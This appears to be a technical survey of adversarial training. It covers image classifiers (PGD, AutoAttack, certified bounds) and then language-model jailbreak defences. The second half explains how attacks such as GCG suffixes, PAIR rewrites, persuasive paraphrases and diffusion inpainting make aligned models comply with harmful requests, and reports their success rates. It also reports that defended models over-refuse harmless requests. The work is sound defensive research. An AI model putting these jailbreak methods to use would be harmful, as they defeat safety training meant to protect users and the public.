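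## Does training on ten-step attacks hold against the strongest possible attacks on images?

PGD training has so far been the standard that single-step methods try to match, but PGD itself only approximates the strongest possible attack. A better search might find harmful changes that PGD misses. A PGD-trained network could then have the same weakness as an FGSM-trained one, though it would be harder to notice.

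### Many starting points, similar losses

Mądry and colleagues based their case for PGD on 100,000 random restarts, which reached similar losses for each image, with no outliers. The searches' endpoints were nevertheless about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" argues that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack that relies on gradients. It compares this to cryptography, which also protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

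The experiment is good evidence of what gradient searches usually find, but it doesn't locate the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Suppose a fraction $p$ of starting points leads to one. The probability that all 100,000 searches miss it is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.003%. In high dimensions, a region that small can still be wide. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and restricting just 20 of them to half their allowed range leaves a region that fills less than a millionth of the allowed set.

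Similar losses can also come with different accuracies, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the answer for an image close to the boundary between two classes. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 PGD steps lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester then used 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on a sample of 1,000 images, and accuracy was 52.9%. Sampling error for that many images is about 1.6 points, so the restarts probably found failures that extra steps did not.

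A third weakness is that every restart climbs the same loss function. If that function misdirects the search over a wide region, all the restarts can miss the same stronger attacks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) ran PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts against four defences, and a different attack still found far more failures in them. Testing PGD properly therefore requires comparing it with a search that has different weaknesses.

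### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks and runs them with the same settings on every model. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks causes a misclassification.

The first attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, and at set points in its 100 steps it checks how often the loss has been rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. The second attack is Auto-PGD with another loss function. Ordinary PGD climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. A network can therefore weaken PGD simply by multiplying all its scores by a large number, without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein's replacement,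 the difference of logits ratio, cancels that scale:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\text{best wrong score}-\text{correct score}}{\text{highest score}-\text{third-highest score}}$$

The correct score is the network's score for the correct class, and the best wrong score is its highest score for any other class. The value is positive only if the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a version that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

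The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, instead of the highest loss within a size limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

The loss function mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist attacks with a per-pixel limit, the best ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Changing only the rule for setting the step size lowered this to 54.00%, while changing only the loss lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

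Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recent papers, and all but one had lower accuracy under attack than their developers had reported. The drop was over 10 points for 13 networks and over 30 for eight. PGD-trained networks lost much less, as this selection of CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon=8/255$ shows.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, original version | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
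| PGD training, stopped early | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% |
| PGD training after adversarial pre-training | 57.4% | 57.23% | 54.92% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |

The last two defences are among the four whose robustness PGD overestimated even with all its restarts. They appeared more robust than PGD training but were far less so. Another network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack with the new loss.

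PGD training did less well on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the early-stopped version's accuracy under attack fell by about a third, from a reported 28.1% to 18.95%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the accuracy of another adversarially trained network fell from 33.38% to 27.6%.

Two comparisons suggest that AutoAttack is about as strong as a very long PGD search against adversarially trained networks. The network that scored 52.9% after 1,000 restarts scored 54.92% under AutoAttack, a difference that the smaller sample could explain. Another network scored 52.81% in its developers' test, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps, and 52.84% under AutoAttack.

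The handwritten digits are a partial exception. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 90.57%. When a black-box attack beats gradient attacks, it is a sign of gradient masking, so even PGD training seems to have hidden a few harmful inputs from gradient attacks. But the difference is only two points, and the network kept most of its robustness.

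### Exact search on small networks

AutoAttack is still a search that can fail. For small networks, a solver can settle the matter by either finding a harmful change or proving that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, exploited the fact that most such networks consist of linear steps and simple switches. A switch, called a ReLU, passes on its input $x$ if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If $x$ must lie between $l$ and $u$, these constraints describe the output $y$ exactly:

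$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge x,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le x-l\,(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

With $a=1$ they force $y=x$, and with $a=0$ they force $y=0$. The solver then looks for an allowed image and a setting of every $a$ that give a wrong class a higher score than the right one. In the worst case it has to try every combination of switch settings, and the number of combinations doubles with each switch. In practice, many switches can't change within the allowed range, so the solver can leave them out. In one PGD-trained network with 400 switches, an average of only 55 per image were undetermined. Checking all 10,000 test digits took about ten hours on eight processors.

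| Network and training | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy under PGD | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| Convolutional, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
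| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

For the first PGD-trained network, PGD overstated the true accuracy by only 0.7 points. The result for the second network is a range because the solver ran out of time on some images. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. On networks trained this way, PGD overstated accuracy by 0.3 points at a perturbation limit of 0.1 and by almost ten points at 0.4.

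That growth is a reason for caution about using PGD as a test, but it doesn't show how well PGD training works at larger limits, because the results include the two PGD-trained networks only at 0.1. The problem could be worse for those networks. PGD training corrects the failures that PGD finds, so the failures that remain may be mostly ones that PGD misses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD overstated the accuracy of a larger certified-trained network by only about one point, so a large error isn't inevitable at the limits researchers normally use.

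PGD mostly missed images whose nearest harmful version was close to the edge of the allowed range. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training could therefore make a network look robust by pushing harmful inputs to just inside that edge, where they still count as failures but PGD seldom finds them.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used another exact solver to measure the smallest change that turns a digit into a chosen wrong class. Their network had only 72 hidden units, and they tried ten images with nine wrong classes each. They compared the solver with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a long gradient search for the smallest harmful change, rather than with PGD. On a PGD-trained network, the solver finished 81 of the 90 cases, and the smallest change averaged 0.193, compared with 0.211 for the attack. In some cases the true minimum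 was 30% or 40% smaller than the change the attack found. Taking a random step before the gradient search hardly helped, but after a small step towards the true minimum, the search found it. The restart experiment could not rule out hidden maxima of this kind.

In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, PGD training raised the smallest harmful change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result, because the solver measured the true minimum. The attack's average error was also about the same on both networks (12% and 11%), so the training had not merely made the attack fail. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the trained network was easier to fool than the untrained one.

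### Training on an upper bound

Exact solvers are too slow to run inside a training loop, but a looser calculation is fast enough. Whereas an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) motivates its method with an example in which PGD missed a successful attack. PGD, run for 200 steps with ten restarts, failed to make a small network misclassify an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two.

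IBP tracks a range for every number in the network. For an image, the centre of each range starts at the pixel value, $\mu_0=x$, and its half-width starts at $r_0=\varepsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns these into

$$\mu_k=W\mu_{k-1}+b,\qquad r_k=|W|\,r_{k-1}$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the method applies the switch to both ends of the range. At the last layer, it takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and computes the loss as if all of these could occur together. If the correct class still wins, no allowed change can fool the network.

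The bound is often loose because the ranges don't capture how numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but each copy has a range of $\pm\varepsilon$, so IBP gives the difference a range of $\pm2\varepsilon$. Over many layers, these errors can grow until the bound is useless. Training on the bound tends to produce networks for which it is tight. Gowal and colleagues made this work by raising $\varepsilon$ slowly from zero and mixing the bound with the ordinary loss on clean images. On their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of images, close to the 32.04% that an exact solver could certify.

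IBP takes less computation than PGD training, adding about two forward passes. On a small digit-recognition network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with PGD-7.

The larger drawback of certified training is lower accuracy, though the loss is small for handwritten digits at a limit of 0.1. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that an IBP-trained network classified 98.87% of clean digits correctly and had certificates for 98.26%. A PGD-trained network kept 98.97% accuracy under attack and may well be just as robust, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each.

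Certified training loses much more accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, one of the certified methods in the benchmark reached 49.96% clean accuracy and had certificates for 35.25% of images. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had 87.14% clean accuracy and kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues used a limit of only 1/255 on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Clean accuracy was 48.48% after PGD training and 15.96% after IBP training. Under PGD attack, accuracy fell to 29.97% and 9.12%, respectively. The IBP network had certificates for only 6.13% of images, which is of little use to someone who could instead have had about 30% accuracy against the best available attack.

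A bound can still help to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Making an attack fail doesn't lower the IBP loss, because no attack is involved in computing it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, combined the two losses, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

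This combined loss, called Exp-IBP, prevented the collapse in FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at both 8/255 and 24/255, where FGSM alone lost all robustness by the third epoch. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs, averaged over five runs. Exp-IBP used N-FGSM, the noisy single-step method, as its attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
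|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, training on the bound alone beat PGD-10 by 1.6 points, and nearly all of its accuracy was certified. So training on ten-step attacks is not always best, even when the final test is an attack. But at 8/255, PGD-10 beat IBP by more than ten points, and on CIFAR-100 both PGD versions beat every method that used the bound.

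De Palma and colleagues also found that adding a bound can cause collapse. On photographs of house numbers at 12/255, N-FGSM did not collapse by itself, but it did when they combined it with the IBP loss in a weighted sum instead of a product. In deep networks the bound can be so large early in training that the sum either effectively leaves it out or becomes unstable. The settings that gave the best robustness at 24/255 also greatly reduced clean accuracy.

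### Changes outside the trained set

All these tests stayed within the trained set $\Delta$, and the training objective gives no guarantee outside it. One response is to train with a larger limit. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained Mądry and colleagues' digit network against 40-step PGD at limits from 0.1 to 1.0, and training did not succeed above 0.3. The method was partly responsible, since Gowal and colleagues later trained digit networks against PGD at 0.4, and their IBP training gave a network with certified accuracy of 85.12% at that limit. On CIFAR-10, networks can be trained at larger limits, but they are less accurate under attack. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack after PGD-10 training fell from 40.14% at 8/255 to 15.14% at 24/255, even though each network was tested at the limit used to train it.

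Attacks also differ in how they can spread the change across an image. The usual limit, $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to each colour value separately. Another common limit, $\ell_2$, caps the total length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, and lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values. The standard limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 0.031, for a total length of 1.74. The $\ell_2$ limit allows a total length of only 0.5, but the attacker can put all of it into a single value, which is 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ cap. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids. Perfect robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ limit guarantees robustness to $\ell_2$ changes only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard $\ell_2$ limit.

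Networks may do better than this guarantee, but the loss is still large in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for the $\ell_\infty$ limit. This figure needs checking because the table describing the networks gives two papers the same identifier.

Other changes don't fit either limit, such as shifting parts of the picture slightly or recolouring it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, relate the difference between two attacks to how far each can move the network's outputs. If the first attack can choose from the set $C_1(x)$ and the second from $C_2(x)$, the average losses $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ satisfy, with high probability,

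$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\|f(x')-f(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

The constant $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. If a developer trains only against the second attack, training may keep the second maximum small, but it does not directly limit the first, so the new attack can do much more damage.

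The bound suggests penalising large movements of the outputs as well as wrong answers. Dai and colleagues did this during the initial training and again when they fine-tuned the network on each new attack. To save time, they searched for the largest movement with a single step. They tested networks on three attacks: an $\ell_2$ attack, one that shifts pixels and one that changes colours. The penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under all three by 5.48 points. Random noise could replace the search with less computation during initial training, but not during fine-tuning, where training on a new attack tends to erase robustness to old ones. The single-step search thus helped to broaden robustness, although the network's main training still used ten-step PGD. The method also relies on the developer learning about each new attack, so it shortens the period of vulnerability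 but doesn't prevent it.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on it for the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024, but only 20 for the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that republishes benchmark scores, gives 71.1% as the best $\ell_\infty$ result. The page lists only three networks and misdates papers from 2021 and 2023 to 2026, so 71.1% is best treated as a lower bound on the record. It is still 27 points above the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the most robust networks used variations of PGD training, and that additional training data helped.

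The ranking depends on AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that developers know in advance, so they can adjust a defence until AutoAttack fails without making the network any harder to fool. RobustBench's maintainers acknowledge this risk in their documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. They invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's own checks flag a score as suspicious, and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. They also restrict entries to keep out defences that only disable gradient attacks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

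*VanillaBench* raises a different objection, that the ranking hides how much accuracy a robust network gives up on unaltered images. It therefore compares each network with a conventionally trained one of the same design. In *Auto-ART*'s list, for example, one network classifies 88.74% of unaltered images correctly and 66.10% under AutoAttack, while another classifies 93.69% and 63.89%. The leaderboard ranks the first higher because it leads by 2.2 points under attack, although it makes almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered images, which are what most users would give it.

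## Do cheap attacks on a language model's internal representations protect it against text attacks?

Developers can afford ten-step training for image classifiers because each attack step takes only one gradient pass. A language model reads words, which an attacker can swap but not nudge, so finding a good attack takes a much longer search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed GCG to find a suffix $s$ that makes a model begin its answer to a harmful request $x$ with an agreeable opening $y_h$:

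$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{V}^m}\ -\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x\oplus s)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $m$ is the number of tokens in the suffix, and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The attack targets only the opening of the response because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to give the harmful content.

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each of the suffix's 20 tokens. It picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has run the model 256,000 times to attack a single request. With these suffixes, Vicuna-7B complied with 99 of 100 harmful requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 56. But adversarial training would need thousands of such suffixes, and would need new ones as the model changed.

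A continuous attack avoids this search by using the gradient to change the tokens' embeddings directly, as PGD does with pixels. Ten steps take 20 forward and backward passes, and GCG needs nearly 13,000 times as many.

### What a continuous attack can reach

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 embeddings in a space with thousands of dimensions. Someone typing a prompt can use only those points, while a continuous attack can also use points between them. If there is no limit on how far it can move each embedding, a continuous attack is at least as strong as any word-swapping attack on a prompt of the same length, because it could move each embedding exactly onto that of another token.

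Training normally sets a tight limit on the attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let the attack move each embedding by up to 5–10% of the average embedding's length. Two token embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 average lengths apart, or 14 to 28 times the limit. The original prompt may therefore be the only text the attack can produce. It can never produce a prompt with an added GCG suffix, because it can only change existing embeddings.

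Even perfect robustness to these continuous attacks would therefore guarantee nothing about text. Whether the protection carries over is a question for experiments.

### Training on GCG

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, a method that trains on GCG itself but spreads the search over many training steps. It keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each training step it improves eight of them with five GCG steps, and every 50 training steps it refreshes a fifth of the pool. After R2D2 training, GCG succeeded against Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

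*HarmBench* reports that R2D2 reduced the success of every attack tested, but helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose until the target complies. The paper suggests that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

### Continuous and latent adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with the ten-step embedding attack. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests $x$, each with a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful one $y_h$, and ordinary prompts $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$. The attack looks for the change $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful answer most probable, and training then minimises

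$$-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where $x+\delta^*$ stands for the changed embeddings. The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. The second term has no lower limit, so training could go on suppressing an answer that the model would already never give. Cut-off values prevent this.

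A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary prompts. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, $p_0$:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y_h\mid x)}$$

The loss reaches its minimum once the preference for the safe answer has grown by a set amount, so training doesn't push the model to drift further. The frozen copy receives the original prompt, without the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found training unstable when the copy received the attacked version.

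In 2024, CAPO stopped every attempt by GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (a genetic search for readable jailbreaks) on 40 test requests to Phi-3-mini, a small model. Fine-tuning another small model, Gemma, in the same way but without attacks gave no robustness, so the embedding attacks produced the gain. A version with a single attack step, the counterpart of FGSM, was about as robust as the ten-step version and slightly less useful.

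Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using continuous attacks as a quick substitute for GCG in testing. With a correlation that high, the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests only four data points. All the models were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, so the result is weak evidence about other models or about attacks that rewrite the request.

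Training against attacks on internal representations does save computation, but the size of the saving depends on how one counts. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million passes through the model for R2D2's whole training run and 553,000 for CAPO's, a ratio of 299. Their R2D2 figure is consistent with improving about 32 attacks per step over 2,000 steps. With *HarmBench*'s settings of eight attacks per step over 500 steps, the ratio would be about 19. *MixAT* (2025) later estimated the cost at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT.

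Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further into the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a model into two parts: $f_\theta$ turns text into internal activations, and $g_\theta$ turns activations into an answer. The attack uses PGD to find a small change to the activations that favours the harmful answer, and training then teaches the model to give the safe one:

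$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),y_s\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y_h\big)$$

A text attack can only work by changing these activations, so LAT might protect against many text attacks. However, a real jailbreak may change them by more than the limit $\varepsilon$, or in a direction that was not tried during training.

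Signs of narrow learning had already appeared in 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model refused requests phrased as commands but often answered the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether the requests were harmful or harmless. The training set consisted mostly of commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased that way.

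### How the 2024 models fared in later tests

*MixAT* retested these methods against seven kinds of input: plain harmful requests, GCG, PAIR, a related method called TAP, AutoDAN, jailbreaks written by people, and paraphrases that use persuasion techniques. The next table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. The "any" column is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the seven worked. The "answered" column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

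| Training | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrase | Human | Any | Answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% | $20 |
| LAT | 20.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
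| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 blocked every GCG attack but failed on 65% of requests when the attacker paraphrased them persuasively. CAT was also much better against GCG than against attacks that rewrite the request. The contrast was sharper on Llama-3-8B, where CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, while the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request, went from 67.5% to 70%.

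The LAT row is a poor guide to the method because training had ruined that model. It scored 22.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. A version trained more gently kept nearly all of its MMLU score, but its accuracy on an easier set of science questions fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, and at least one attack still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. That rate was only 40% for the LAT developers' own Llama-3-8B model, but the *MixAT* researchers could not reproduce it with the published code.

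PAIR's success rates vary widely between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT on Zephyr, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, which reverses the ranking. The rate depends on the attacking model, the number of attempts and the judge that decides what is harmful. Both papers used only 40 requests, so a single request can change the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

### Mixing paraphrases and embedding attacks

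The MixAT method starts from a paraphrase and then applies the embedding attack on top of it. If $R(x)$ is the set of persuasive paraphrases of a request, the attack searches

$$\big\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

Paraphrasing a request changes its text more than a small change to the embeddings can, and the embedding attack then searches the area around the paraphrase. Half the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the original requests.

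Training on both kinds of attack protects a model better than training on either alone. Zephyr remained vulnerable to at least one attack on 77.5% of requests when trained only on paraphrases, and on 70% when trained only on embedding attacks. Alternating between the two lowered the rate to 22.5%, and stacking them lowered it to 15%. The difference between alternating and stacking is only three requests, but stacking also did better on Llama-3-8B, where the rate was 25%, compared with 37.5% for alternating.

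Training took less time than CAT, mainly because it used 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG to training required about eight times as much compute, although GCG produced only a tenth of the training examples and ran for 100 steps instead of 500. On Llama-3-8B, adding it reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 22.5% to 2.5%.

The attacks had to keep up with the model. When the researchers generated all of them in advance on the untrained model, the rate for "any" attack doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The main results table gives 15% for Zephyr, not 12.5%.)

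Some of the protection comes from refusing more requests of every kind. After MixAT training, Llama-3-8B answered only 40% of the harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, down from 98%. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a model that refuses most borderline requests will also refuse many attacks.

### Short suffixes and long ones

Another way to save computation is to keep GCG but search for shorter suffixes. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five open-weight models on GCG suffixes of different lengths. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length, so the training attacks covered almost none of the inputs that the models later resisted.

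To explain this, Fu and colleagues analysed a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that learns regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains several pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a new input, and the model has to predict its output. The attacker adds $M$ further examples and can move the input of each within a small ball. For a model trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and tested against $M_{\text{test}}$, they proved an upper bound on the error that grows with

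$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

If the training suffixes are twice as long, the attacker needs suffixes four times as long as before to bring this term back to its old value. For a model trained on 20-token suffixes, the term rises from 0.22 against 20-token attacks to 0.55 against 120-token attacks. Keeping it at 0.22 against 120-token attacks would require training on suffixes of about 49 tokens. On the real models, GCG's success rate rose with this ratio.

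The bound applies to longer suffix attacks but not to attacks that rewrite the request instead, the kind that R2D2 failed against.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended the analysis to embedding attacks. They gave the linear transformer an embedding matrix $W^E$, trained it against changes to the embeddings, and tested it against changes to the original inputs. Their upper bound on the error under these input attacks falls as the limit on the embedding changes used in training grows. They think this explains why continuous adversarial training protects against text attacks.

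That explanation leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that swapping one word in real text can move an embedding far outside the training limit. In their model, the inputs are continuous and the embedding is a linear map, so a small change $\delta$ to the input always makes a small change $W^E\delta$ to the embedding. The proof therefore shows that robustness carries over when changes to the input and changes to the embedding are closely related, but it is an open question whether they are in language models.

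Fu and Wang used the theory to improve CAT by adding a penalty on the spread of the singular values of $W^E$. These values measure how much $W^E$ stretches changes in different directions, and the bound favours values that are neither very large nor very small. In tests on six models and six attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves CAT's attack unchanged, but gives difficult examples more weight in the loss.

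### Robust on the training prompts

A model can also fail because training covered too few prompts, even if the attack on each one was strong. Zhu and Rao (2023) showed this in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether film reviews were positive, using ten-step attacks on its embeddings. The loss on attacked training reviews fell almost to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test reviews rose throughout training.

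This is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in image classifiers, but it began much earlier in training. BERT had also adapted to the length of the attack. Its accuracy fell sharply even on the training reviews when Zhu and Rao attacked them with more than ten steps. Extra steps could move the attack further from the original text, so the fall may be due to larger changes as well as a better search. Flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level, helped, but weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not stop the rise in test loss.

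In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods for language models have the same gap. They cite earlier studies in which safety-trained models answered harmful requests translated into another language or put into the past tense. The attacker didn't need to optimise these ordinary sentences for a particular model. Hu and colleagues argue that continuous training makes a model robust around each training prompt, but that a few hundred prompts are a poor sample of the ways to ask for something harmful.

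Their own tests use a different attack, called inpainting. A diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers, so when the attacker gives it a harmful answer, it can fill in a prompt that could plausibly have come before. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses the same technique to create training data. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the undefended model, and ran CAT on those.

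The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 behaviours from a different benchmark. The Best-of-N attack randomly alters a prompt until one version works.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
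| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT with GCG would have looked almost unbreakable if it had not been tested against inpainting, a new attack in which a diffusion model writes fluent prompts. Inpainting raised the worst-case attack success rate to 77%, even though it didn't use the target model's gradients.

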